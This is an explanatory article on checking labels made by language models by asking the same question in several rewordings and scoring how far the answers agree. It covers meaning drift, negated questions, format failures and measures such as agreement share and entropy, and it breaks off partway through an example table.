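# Checking labels made by language models by asking the same question in different words

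## Labels made by language models, and the idea of asking twice

A label is the answer attached to a data point, such as the category of a news story, the verdict on an essay, or the answer to a quiz question. Researchers and engineers need thousands of labels, and for a long time they paid people to write them. Much of this work is now done by large language models, which are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions. A data point is called synthetic when a model supplies the label, and sometimes the text too. Some of these labels are wrong, and there is usually no answer key to show which. An easy check is to ask the model the same question several times in different words. Researchers can then look more closely at any data point whose answers contradict each other.

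### Where the labels go, and why there is no answer key

Many labels made by language models end up as training data. Developers prompt one model for instructions, dialogues and worked reasoning, then use the output to train or test another, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The quality of this data varies. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three models labelled texts for media bias and a majority vote settled each label. Classifiers trained on the 48,330 resulting labels matched classifiers trained on human labels. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) generated 10,000 course reviews to fit labels chosen beforehand. They warn that in data of this kind the label often doesn't match the text.

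Social scientists use language models for text coding, which means sorting speeches, posts or articles into categories defined in a written codebook. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a model as a measuring instrument, for a total of 50 tasks. For eight of those tasks, the papers reported no check on the labels. Advice on method is hardly stricter. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, 48 of which ignored validation.

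The other major use of these labels is evaluation. Companies that test AI systems often have a model grade the output, and the grade is a label like any other. Ding (2026) writes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that grading by a model is increasingly the default in business settings.

A gold label is a label that someone takes as correct for the purpose of measurement, usually because people or an answer key supplied it. Gold labels are expensive and therefore scarce, and anyone who had them for every data point would not need the model, so researchers usually settle for a small sample. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers run human evaluations, GPT-4o-mini read the papers that the team could not annotate by hand. The team tested it on 125 hand-labelled papers and reported only the questions on which it scored above 0.75. That is more careful than much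 of the field (Desai and colleagues found a case in which a sample of 50 posts stood in for 68,000). From a sample, researchers can estimate that a column of labels is 80% accurate, but they can't tell which labels outside the sample are wrong.

For many tasks there is a more basic problem than cost. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that when a model and a human coder disagree, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings. They each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, making a yes-or-no decision about each text. Their pairwise agreement, the fraction of pairs of answers that give the same label, ranged from 98.7% for negative campaigning to 53.3% for emotive rhetoric, close to the 50% expected from tossing coins. They had deliberately skipped training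 and discussion, so a practised team would probably agree more often. Still, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) notes irreconcilable disagreement between annotators on almost all tasks in language processing and computer vision.

### One data point through the whole check

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts about football and wants to know which are offensive. One of them reads "Our keeper couldn't catch a cold." The researcher sends it to a model with the question "Is the following post offensive?", and the model answers yes. Desai and colleagues report that a published study used this exact wording for the question without defining "offensive".

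In a fresh conversation, the researcher sends the same post with "Would you describe this post as offensive?" and gets another yes. In a third conversation, the researcher asks "Does the post below count as offensive?" and gets a no. The second and third questions are rephrasings of the first, meaning they are worded differently but have the same correct answer. The agreement share, the fraction of answers that match the most common one, is two thirds. The researcher decided beforehand to accept only unanimous answers, so the post gets a flag.

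If the post has one correct label and the three questions really ask the same thing, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The method is appealing because the researcher can know this without any gold labels. The flag does not show which answer is wrong, and the majority answer is not necessarily right. A stale joke about a goalkeeper is arguably not offensive, in which case the lone "no" was correct. Either assumption may also be false, because a rephrased question can have a slightly different meaning, or the researcher may never have decided whether mockery counts as offensive. If the model had answered "yes" all three times, the post would not have been flagged, even if "yes" was wrong.

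Suppose the check flags 120 of the 1,000 posts. The researcher sets them aside and keeps 880, a coverage of 88%. Any report of how accurate the kept labels are should also include coverage, because a check could let no errors through by flagging every post, which would leave no data to use.

### Same words, other words, another model

The researcher could instead have sent the first question three times, unchanged. A model normally picks each next word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature raises or lowers, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeating the prompt measures how much the label varies because of this randomness, but it can't detect a bias that the wording introduces every time. If the word "offensive" in that exact sentence makes the model more likely to answer yes, it will do so on every run, and only a change of wording could reveal the effect.

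The researcher could instead have asked three different models. But models differ in training and ability, so their disagreement is harder to interpret. It may mean that the post is difficult or that one of the models is weak. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues, who ran 13 models on their texts, advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another.

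Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, treat repeated samples, varied prompts and varied models as separate kinds of reliability, each with its own allotment of queries. The slides of *Prompt Stability Scoring*, a project on text annotation, liken running the same prompt again to having one coder redo the job, and describe running a reworded prompt as "(sort of)" like hiring a second coder. The second comparison is loose because a reworded prompt still goes to the same model with the same training, so its answer is much less independent than another person's would be.

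It also matters which words change. Camuffo and colleagues write the model's input as a chain of parts:

$$s = \operatorname{concat}(r, k, p, x, \operatorname{options}(\mathcal{Y}))$$

Here *r* is the general instruction or scoring rubric, *k* is the background, *p* is the prompt that names the concept and the form of the answer, and *x* is the item. The last part lists the permitted labels. In the football example, *p* changed and *x* stayed the same. *Prompt Stability Scoring* also keeps the texts to be coded the same and uses a program to paraphrase the prompt.

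Rewording *x* is a different experiment. Changing the post to "Our goalkeeper is not very good at catching the ball" removes the mockery, which is what the label was about. With a quiz question, the item is the question itself, so there is little else to reword. Rewording it usually does less harm, since "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Which author wrote *Emma*?" have the same answer. Results from one kind of rewording need not hold for the other.

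### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers treated agreement as a sign of quality long before language models existed. Inter-annotator agreement measures how far several people give the same labels to the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, interprets high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and low agreement as a sign of vague instructions, insufficient training or a subjective task. Raw percentages can be misleadingly high because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Two annotators who each label 90% of posts harmless at random, without reading them, will agree on 82%. Researchers therefore usually report coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

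Intra-annotator agreement, which compares a person's labels with the same person's earlier ones, more closely resembles asking a model twice, but few studies measure it. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found 56 papers that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items from four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so both figures are lower than ordinary data would give. The team hoped to use the two figures to distinguish matters of opinion, where people disagree with one another but keep their own labels, from ambiguous items, where people also change their own labels. When two experts sorted the items by hand, their categories did not correspond to the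 agreement scores.

Models can label more consistently than people without being more accurate. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert and three families of models repeatedly label passages of Sumerian myths, a task with no correct answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.17 to 0.29, while the models' agreement with their own was 0.50 to 0.85. Some of the gap is because the expert waited weeks or months between rounds and the models did not.

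*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) made the first large automatic use of the idea in this line of work, to filter synthetic questions. In one example, a model picked a possible answer, "1903", from a passage about baseball. A second model wrote a question to fit that answer, "When did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?" A third model, given only the passage and the question, also answered "1903". The filter kept an example only if the two answers matched, so it kept this one. From eight million passages, it kept 2.4 million examples with one set of models (30% coverage) and 3.2 million with another (40%).

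The team also inspected 90 examples by hand. Of the 46 that had passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. Examples that passed were more than twice as likely to be correct, but most of them were wrong. Even so, training on the filtered data gave better models than training on unfiltered data.

Later papers changed the method. Because the filter discards some sound questions, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, generated two questions per answer so that one might pass. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) used a different model, preferably a stronger one, as the checker than the one being trained. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote each question and answer, then answered the question again with the original answer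 removed.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated sampling to get better answers. They had a model reason through each problem 40 times and took the most common answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also observed that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, so low agreement could serve as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

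They also tried swapping or reordering the worked examples in the prompt, but a vote over those variants helped much less. This is weak evidence about rephrasing as a check, because the question's wording stayed the same and the vote was meant to improve the answer, whereas a check only has to show that the answer is shaky. Portillo Wightman, DeLucia and Dredze used agreement across prompts for that second purpose, to estimate a model's confidence, in *Strength in Numbers* (2023), a paper cited in the review *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024).

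### Ranking well and being calibrated

An agreement share is a score, and we can want two different things from it. The first is that right answers score higher than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For example, a model might label five data points, using ten wordings of the question for each. Three labels are correct, with agreement shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with 0.7 and 0.5. The correct label scores higher in five of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong label (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a win. Ties are common in small checks. With three wordings and a yes-or-no question, for example, the agreement share can only be two thirds or one. In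 a test of GPT-4 on medical questions, *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023) reported an AUROC of 0.77 for agreement among repeated answers, against 0.71 for the model's stated confidence.

The second property is calibration, or how closely the stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. If 100 data points have an agreement share of 0.9 and 90 of the labels are correct, the score is well calibrated there. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident. AUROC cannot detect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example above would halve the stated confidence but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

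Ding reports a case in which agreement was a poor guide to correctness. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered four-option, graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer on those questions was wrong 48% of the time. Ding does not treat agreement as a probability in the strict sense, since with four options even random guessing would produce agreement of about a quarter.

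## Writing rephrasings that keep the meaning

The rephrasings in the football example were short and easy to write, but each one still had to change the words enough that a shaky answer might change, while keeping the correct answer the same.

The difficulty of writing rephrasings depends on what the researcher rewords. If one question applies to all 1,000 posts, five wordings of it are enough for the whole data set, and a careful person can read all five. In a data set of 1,000 quiz questions, each question needs its own rephrasings. At five per question, that makes 5,000, which few people want to read, so a model writes them and usually a model checks them too.

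### Eight ways to reword a question

Here are eight ways to vary the question "Is the following post offensive?", roughly from mild to strong.

| Change | Example | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Is the message below offensive?" | The answer depends on particular words |
| Sentence structure | "Does the following post count as offensive?" | The answer depends on grammar |
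| Full rewriting | "Read the post below and decide whether the word 'offensive' applies to it." | The answer depends on how the task is put |
| Expansion | "Taking into account its wording, its tone and its likely target, is the following post offensive?" | Extra detail shifts the answer |
| Order of options | "Inoffensive or offensive?" in place of "Offensive or inoffensive?" | The model favours a place in the list |
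| Answer format | "Answer A for offensive or B for inoffensive" in place of yes or no | The model favours a certain word or symbol |
| Leading question | "This post is offensive, isn't it?" | The model goes along with whoever is asking |
| Negated question | "Is the following post inoffensive?" | The model handles negation badly, or favours "yes" |

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) rephrased multiple-choice science questions by using synonyms, changing the structure, rewriting them fully and expanding them. One question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The correct option is saliva in the mouth, and two of the wrong ones are enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote the rephrasings. Its synonyms, such as "gastrointestinal tract" for "digestive system", kept the meaning. Its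 full rewrite asked both when and where the change happens. Its expansion accidentally became a leading question by mentioning "enzyme secretion", which points towards the two wrong options that contain the word "enzymes".

Some researchers make only one kind of change in each rephrasing, so that if the answers change, they know which feature of the wording was responsible. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models change only the prepositions ("results of the competition" to "results for the competition"), only replace words with synonyms, or only switch between active and passive. Two other versions put the text into formal English or African American English. The dialect version also tests whether a model treats people differently because of how they write.

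Free rewriting is risky when a single number or qualifier decides the answer. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed rules for such questions. It changes the order of the options in multiple-choice questions and the names of people in arithmetic problems. In one problem, a restaurant opens two days a week and takes six reservations a night, and each party orders two $5 meals and a $5 bottle of wine. The restaurant earns $180 a week, but ChatGPT answered $240 when the owner was named Tom and $108 when the owner was named Kanan.

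The team checked a sample by hand and found that every option swap and 99% of the name swaps kept the original meaning (the failures involved mix-ups between animals' names and people's). Such swaps rarely change the meaning, but they test only whether the model is sensitive to positions and names. Option swaps also need careful scoring, because a model that picks option B both before and after the swap has changed its answer.

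### How meaning drift creates a false contradiction

Meaning drift is an unintended change in what a question asks when it is rephrased, which may change the correct answer. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about simulated research data, contains a clear example. The original question asks for the variance, or spread, of a second measurement in only those trials where an oscillation took at most 269.3 seconds to die out. Qwen3 4B, another small open model, rephrased the condition as oscillations that "have not yet died out within 269.3 seconds", which selects exactly the trials that the original excludes.

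Suppose there are four trials, with times of 100, 200, 300 and 400 seconds and measurements of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The original question covers the first two trials, and its correct answer is 0.01. The rephrased question covers the last two, and its correct answer is 0.04. The check will flag the data point even if the model answers both questions correctly.

Rewording an annotation question can change its meaning in ways that are usually hard to notice. "Would this post offend anyone?" sets a lower bar than "Is this post offensive?", so a model could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second. Even one synonym can change which category the question is about, as when "abusive" replaces "offensive" and the codebook has a separate category for each. It is safest to keep the category's name and definition unchanged and reword only the rest of the question.

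### Filtering out bad rephrasings

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 models change their answers when only the wording changes. The models did so often, but that result would mean little if the rephrasings had also changed the meaning of the questions. The team therefore put every rephrasing through a series of tests.

First, GPT-4.1-mini writes several versions of each question. Each request includes either one tip, such as reordering the clauses or switching to the passive, or a tone, such as polite or casual, along with an instruction not to change the meaning.

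Next, a program removes near-copies. It counts the words that the rephrasing shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and rejects the rephrasing if the result is 0.8 or more. "Who wrote the book *Emma*?" shares four of its five words with "Who wrote the novel *Emma*?", which gives 0.8, so the program rejects it. "Which author wrote *Emma*?" shares two words with the three-word question "Who wrote *Emma*?", which gives 0.67, so the program keeps it. Because this measure ignores word order, the program would also reject a rephrasing that only moves a clause from the end of a question to the beginning, even though reordering clauses is one of the tips.

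GPT-4.1-mini then judges whether the two questions have the same meaning and assumptions, with no constraint added or removed, and whether they are interchangeable. It must reply with a single YES or NO.

The last automatic test is two-way entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. "The keeper dropped the ball twice" entails "The keeper dropped the ball", but not the reverse, because the keeper may have dropped it only once. If each text entails the other, neither contains information that the other lacks. A one-way test would miss either lost details or added ones, depending on its direction. Questions are neither true nor false, so entailment applies to them more loosely, but "Which keeper dropped the ball twice?" still contains a condition that "Which keeper dropped the ball?" does not. A separate model trained to recognise entailment scores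 each direction, and the team set the threshold at 0.75.

Finally, five people compared about 1,250 pairs and judged whether the two questions in each pair had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The agreement rates for two other data sets were between these figures.

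These figures are reassuring for a single rephrasing but less so for a whole set. Suppose 5% of the rephrasings that pass have drifted, and that drift strikes at random. A data point with eight rephrasings then has about a one in three chance of containing at least one bad one:

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The share of false flags should be lower than this, because some rephrasings drift in meaning without changing the correct answer, and the bad rephrasings probably cluster on the same awkward questions. But a researcher who flags every data point without a unanimous answer should still expect some false flags.

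Another weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini both writes the rephrasings and judges them, so it may misread a question the same way twice. Faghih and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems by adding a second judge and keeping only the rephrasings that both judges approved. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%, but the average number of rephrasings per problem fell from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini.

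A simpler filter can also work fairly well. For open questions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model itself whether the rephrased question "describes the same thing as the original question" and removed any it marked "Contradicted". In a sample they checked by hand, 93% to 95% of rephrasings kept the meaning, depending on the model that wrote them.

Filters work much better on some kinds of rewording than on others. Chataigner and colleagues had people rate 4,452 rephrasings on whether they followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural, then tuned automatic rules to reproduce those ratings. Of the rephrasings the rules accepted, people also accepted 93% of the changes to formal style but only 43% of the switches between active and passive. When asked to switch voice, the models often rearranged the sentence without changing the voice, replaced words with synonyms or dropped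 part of the content.

When no rephrasing passed, the team kept the original sentence. A label check should not do this, because it would then ask the model the same question twice and count the matching answers as agreement between two wordings.

### Mild or strong rewording

A near-copy of a question is unlikely to change its meaning, but it may give the researcher no new information, because a model that misreads the original will probably misread the near-copy in the same way. Heavier rewording is more likely to change an unreliable answer, but it is also more likely to change what the question means.

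In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Mistral-7B correctly answered 74% of the questions in one set in their original wording. When it answered ten rephrasings of each question and the team took the most common answer, accuracy fell to 62% with synonyms and 53% with full rewriting. The team suspects that some rephrasings completely destroyed the meaning. A model that writes better than Mistral-7B would presumably preserve more of it.

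More rewriting did not always do more damage, though. Expansion adds the most words, yet its accuracy was 60%, close to that of synonyms. Synonyms and expansion also gave the most useful confidence scores on average across the team's experiments. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to how risky or informative a rephrasing is. When a researcher uses the same wordings for all the data, testing them on a small sample with gold labels is a better guide. If one wording gives much lower accuracy than the others, it has either changed the question or confused the model, and the researcher should drop it.

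### Negated pairs

A negated question is not strictly a rephrasing, because its correct answer is different. If a post is offensive, the correct answer to "Is the following post offensive?" is yes and the correct answer to "Is the following post inoffensive?" is no, so a model that answers yes to both is inconsistent. The simplest solution is to translate each answer into a label before counting. A "no" to the negated question becomes "offensive", and the researcher can then calculate the agreement share as usual. This works only with two labels. If the categories are sport, politics and finance, knowing that a story is not about sport still leaves two possible labels.

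The same rule applies to probabilities. If a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7, it should give "not offensive" 0.3. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models must break this rule because they distribute probability over strings of words. "The post is offensive" and "The post is not offensive" share the total probability with every other possible string, so their probabilities add up to less than one. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" avoids that problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers to "Is the post offensive?" and "Is the post not offensive?" will be consistent.

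Negated pairs can expose a bias that ordinary rephrasings miss. A model that always answers yes will give consistent answers to twenty affirmative wordings, but it will also answer yes to a negated one, which reveals the bias. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short logic problems and found some close to this extreme. On questions without negation, the tiny Qwen3 0.6B was right 99.7% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 3% of the time when it was no.

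Negation also causes errors in models that do well on the plain question. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 68% to 71% on the plain forms and 29% to 58% on the negated ones. The form of the negation made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid", well below the 50% expected from guessing.

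Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" is ambiguous. It can be a request for agreement, in which case "yes" means "yes, it is correct", and many people would answer it that way. "Incorrect" or "false" is therefore a better choice for negated versions. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models may do better than these figures when they reason before answering.

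Open questions cause similar trouble. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid would answer. The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first got right, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in six base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. One of them, Llama-3.1, answered 95.5% of positive prompts and 54.6% of negated ones correctly.

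In the six open models that Yoon and colleagues examined, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. This is the opposite of what a label check needs, because the check would flag correct answers most often when the model was most confident in them.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested whether negating a question changes a model's judgment itself or only its reply. They asked models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and fitted a simple formula, called a readout, that predicts correctness from the numbers inside the network. The readout had an AUROC of 0.815 with the plain question. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same readout's AUROC fell to 0.650, close to the 0.665 of the models' actual replies.

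The team then compared the internal numbers for the same item under different instructions and found that they shifted along a small set of directions. Removing those directions brought the readout back up to 0.802. The team also fitted the readout to the models' own replies to the plain question. On items where negation had produced a contradictory reply, the readout still predicted the reply to the plain question with an AUROC of 0.953. The model seems to keep its judgment under negation, and much of the error arises when it has to express that judgment. The experiments covered models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

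A flag from a negated pair may therefore mean only that the model mishandled the negation, while its label for the plain question was correct. Mixing such pairs with ordinary rephrasings would add false flags, so it makes more sense to score them separately, after a trial on items with known answers. Answer formats that reverse the usual meaning of a word need the same caution. When Jang and colleagues told the models to answer "No" for correct, the AUROC of the replies was only 0.617. Switching from yes and no to the letters A and B barely affected the readout, so plain letters look like a safer change of format.

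### Adding a sentence and leaving the question alone

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid rewording, partly because a paraphrase can change a prompt's meaning. They keep the question intact and put a neutral sentence before it. For example, they precede "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" with "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." The added sentence must stay within the same broad topic, do more than restate the question, and neither support nor contradict any answer. They collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence, then measure how far the distribution of answers has shifted. On their benchmarks, this measure predicted correctness somewhat better than paraphrasing did.

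This method keeps the question's exact words, so a condition such as "at most 269.3" cannot turn into its opposite. But like repeated sampling, it is less likely than rephrasing to reveal a bias caused by the question's wording. A neutral sentence is also harder to write for a judgment than for a fact. For example, the seemingly neutral sentence "Football fans often tease goalkeepers", placed before the post about the keeper who couldn't catch a cold, suggests that the post is only a joke.

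## Turning several answers into a score and a flag

Once the rephrasings are ready, the researcher needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose there are seven wordings of the question about offensive football posts. For each post, the check has five steps:

1. Collect the answers. Send the post to the model once with each wording, in a fresh conversation each time.
2. Map each answer to a label. "Yes", "Yes, it is" and "Offensive" all become "offensive". If an answer contains no usable label, mark it as missing.
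3. Score the agreement. Count the answers for each label and turn the counts into one number, such as the agreement share.
4. Compare the score with a threshold set beforehand.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, output the most common label. If not, flag the post.

In step 1, Flouro and Chadwick (*Hallucinations Live in Variance*, 2026) have the model always pick the most probable next word, so that any difference between answers comes from the wording and not from chance. This works only approximately, because tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic can still change an answer, especially in borderline cases (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, 2024).

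### Deciding when two answers match

With fixed categories, two answers match if they map to the same category. On an ordered scale, some disagreements are bigger than others. The fact-checking site PolitiFact, for example, rates claims on six levels from "true" to "pants on fire". Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, numbers the levels and scores each pair of answers as

$$1 - \frac{|s_i - s_j|}{D}$$

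where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two ratings and $D$ is the largest possible difference, here 5. Neighbouring ratings score 0.8 and ratings at opposite ends score 0. Suppose four answers give one rating and three give another. The average over all 21 pairs is 0.89 if the two ratings are neighbours and 0.43 if they are at opposite ends. Exact matching would treat both cases the same.

Distance scores can look high even when the answers are poor. Ratings picked at random from six levels would still score 0.61 on average, so a threshold that suits exact matching may be far too lenient for distance scores. The scoring method also changes how stable a model appears. In Liu's PolitiFact data, agreement between pairs of prompts varied by about 3 percentage points when scored by distance, but ranged from 46% to 71% by exact match.

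Free-text answers first need sorting into groups by meaning, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, the same two-way test that Faghih and colleagues used on questions. Each group then counts as one label. Farquhar and colleagues got their answers by repeated sampling, but the grouping works the same way for answers to rephrased questions.

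This test can be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and they looked inconsistent. Looser matching, such as counting shared letters or words, can be too lenient. The drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, so a model that sometimes answers KRAS G12D is wrong, even though only one letter differs.

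A language model can also judge whether two answers match. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes this as more flexible than entailment. Whichever method the researcher uses, a sample of its decisions is worth comparing with human ones. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) did this with three volunteers, who judged 903 pairs of answers to reworded questions.

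### Broken formats that look like contradictions

A model may answer "Offensive" to one wording and "This would probably upset some people, so I'd say yes" to another. Both answers give the same label, but a program that compares the strings will record a contradiction.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found that rewording a prompt often leads models to give answers outside the permitted set. They wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and tested five compact models. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the answers to its variants contained the correct label. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the permitted set, but that leaves no room for permitted but wrong labels, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes. The type of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did.

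Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured label agreement separately from format compliance. Eight small open models had to sort 4,000 news stories into four categories and reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the label, a supporting quotation and three key phrases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the original prompt and one rewording produced the same label on 94% of the stories, but both replies contained readable JSON on only 31%. One unreadable reply correctly gave the label "Sports" but left out the brackets around the list of key phrases. A program that treated every unreadable reply as a disagreement would have flagged most of the stories.

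Maiti and Chowdhury avoided this by searching even broken replies for one of the four category names. When they ran the original prompt three times, Qwen2.5-7B gave readable JSON in all three runs for 98% of the stories, so the rewording, not chance, caused the breakdown. The search worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which gave the same label in all three runs for 34% of the stories, almost exactly the share with readable JSON in all three runs (35%). This suggests that the search often found no label in Olmo's replies, rather than a different one. A search can also return the wrong label when one label contains another, because "offensive" appears in both "inoffensive" and "not offensive".

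Researchers differ on what to do with an answer that has no usable label. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test for models, marks it as wrong. That is reasonable in an exam, but in a label check it would make the labels look less accurate than they are. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, give it its own label, "N/A", but seven unusable answers would then count as perfect agreement. It is safer to ask again, leave out any answer that still fails, and flag data points with too few usable answers. But a reply such as "It depends on the context" may mean that the post is ambiguous, so the researcher should keep it as a sign of disagreement.

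Leaving out unusable answers also helps show whether formatting errors caused the disagreement. When Barrie and colleagues did this, agreement rose sharply for sorting survey answers by political issue, which suggested that malformed output was the main cause. Agreement hardly improved for predicting people's votes from sparse profiles, so the labels themselves were unstable.

The simplest way to prevent format failures is to end every wording with the same format instruction, as Barrie and colleagues do. But the instruction can affect the answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with prompts that request JSON or one of four other formats, and reports that answers are less varied with structured output. Less varied answers agree more often without necessarily being more accurate, so a researcher who changes the format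 should set the threshold again.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a data point has $k$ usable answers, of which $n_a$ give label $a$. The three common measures are

$$\text{agreement share} = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k}\ln\frac{n_a}{k}$$

If six of seven answers are "offensive" and one is "inoffensive", the agreement share is 6/7, or 0.857. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and 15 of them match, so pairwise agreement is 0.714. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.410 nats. If the split is four to three, the agreement share is 0.571. Nine of the 21 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.429. The entropy is 0.683 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two labels.

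| Split of seven answers | Agreement share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.410 |
| 4–3 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.683 |
| 4–1–1–1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 1.154 |
| 3–3–1 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 1.004 |

When there are only two labels and every data point has the same number of answers, all three measures rank the data points in the same order. With more labels, the rankings can differ. For example, seven answers split 4–3 or 4–1–1–1 have the same agreement share, because it depends only on the most common label, but pairwise agreement and entropy both indicate less consistency for 4–1–1–1. If the split is 3–3–1 instead of 4–1–1–1, the agreement share is lower, pairwise agreement is the same, and entropy is lower, which indicates more consistency.

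When a check outputs the most common label, a clear lead for that label seems more important. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, propose subtracting the second-largest share from the largest. The result is 0.43 when seven answers split 4–1–1–1 and 0 when they split 3–3–1. In their tests, which used repeated sampling, none of the three measures they compared (this gap, the agreement share and entropy) was best for every model.

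Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1, but they don't all use the same maximum. Errica and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of permitted labels, which keeps data points in the same order as raw entropy does. Lyu and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of labels that appeared. Under their rule, a 4–3 split scores 0.99 and a 4–1–1–1 split scores 0.83, so the data point with four different answers looks more consistent than the one with two.

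Entropy also tends to be too low when calculated from few answers, a bias that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) and *SENECA* (2026) try to correct. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two labels, so that the true entropy is 0.693. With three answers, the calculated entropy averages only 0.477. The agreement share is too high, averaging 0.75 instead of 0.5. Pairwise agreement averages the correct 0.5, so it is safer to use when some data points have fewer usable answers than others.

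### Scoring a data point, a wording or a whole data set

The same answers can be used to judge the labels or the wordings. Here are four posts with three wordings:

| Post | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| B | offensive | offensive | inoffensive |
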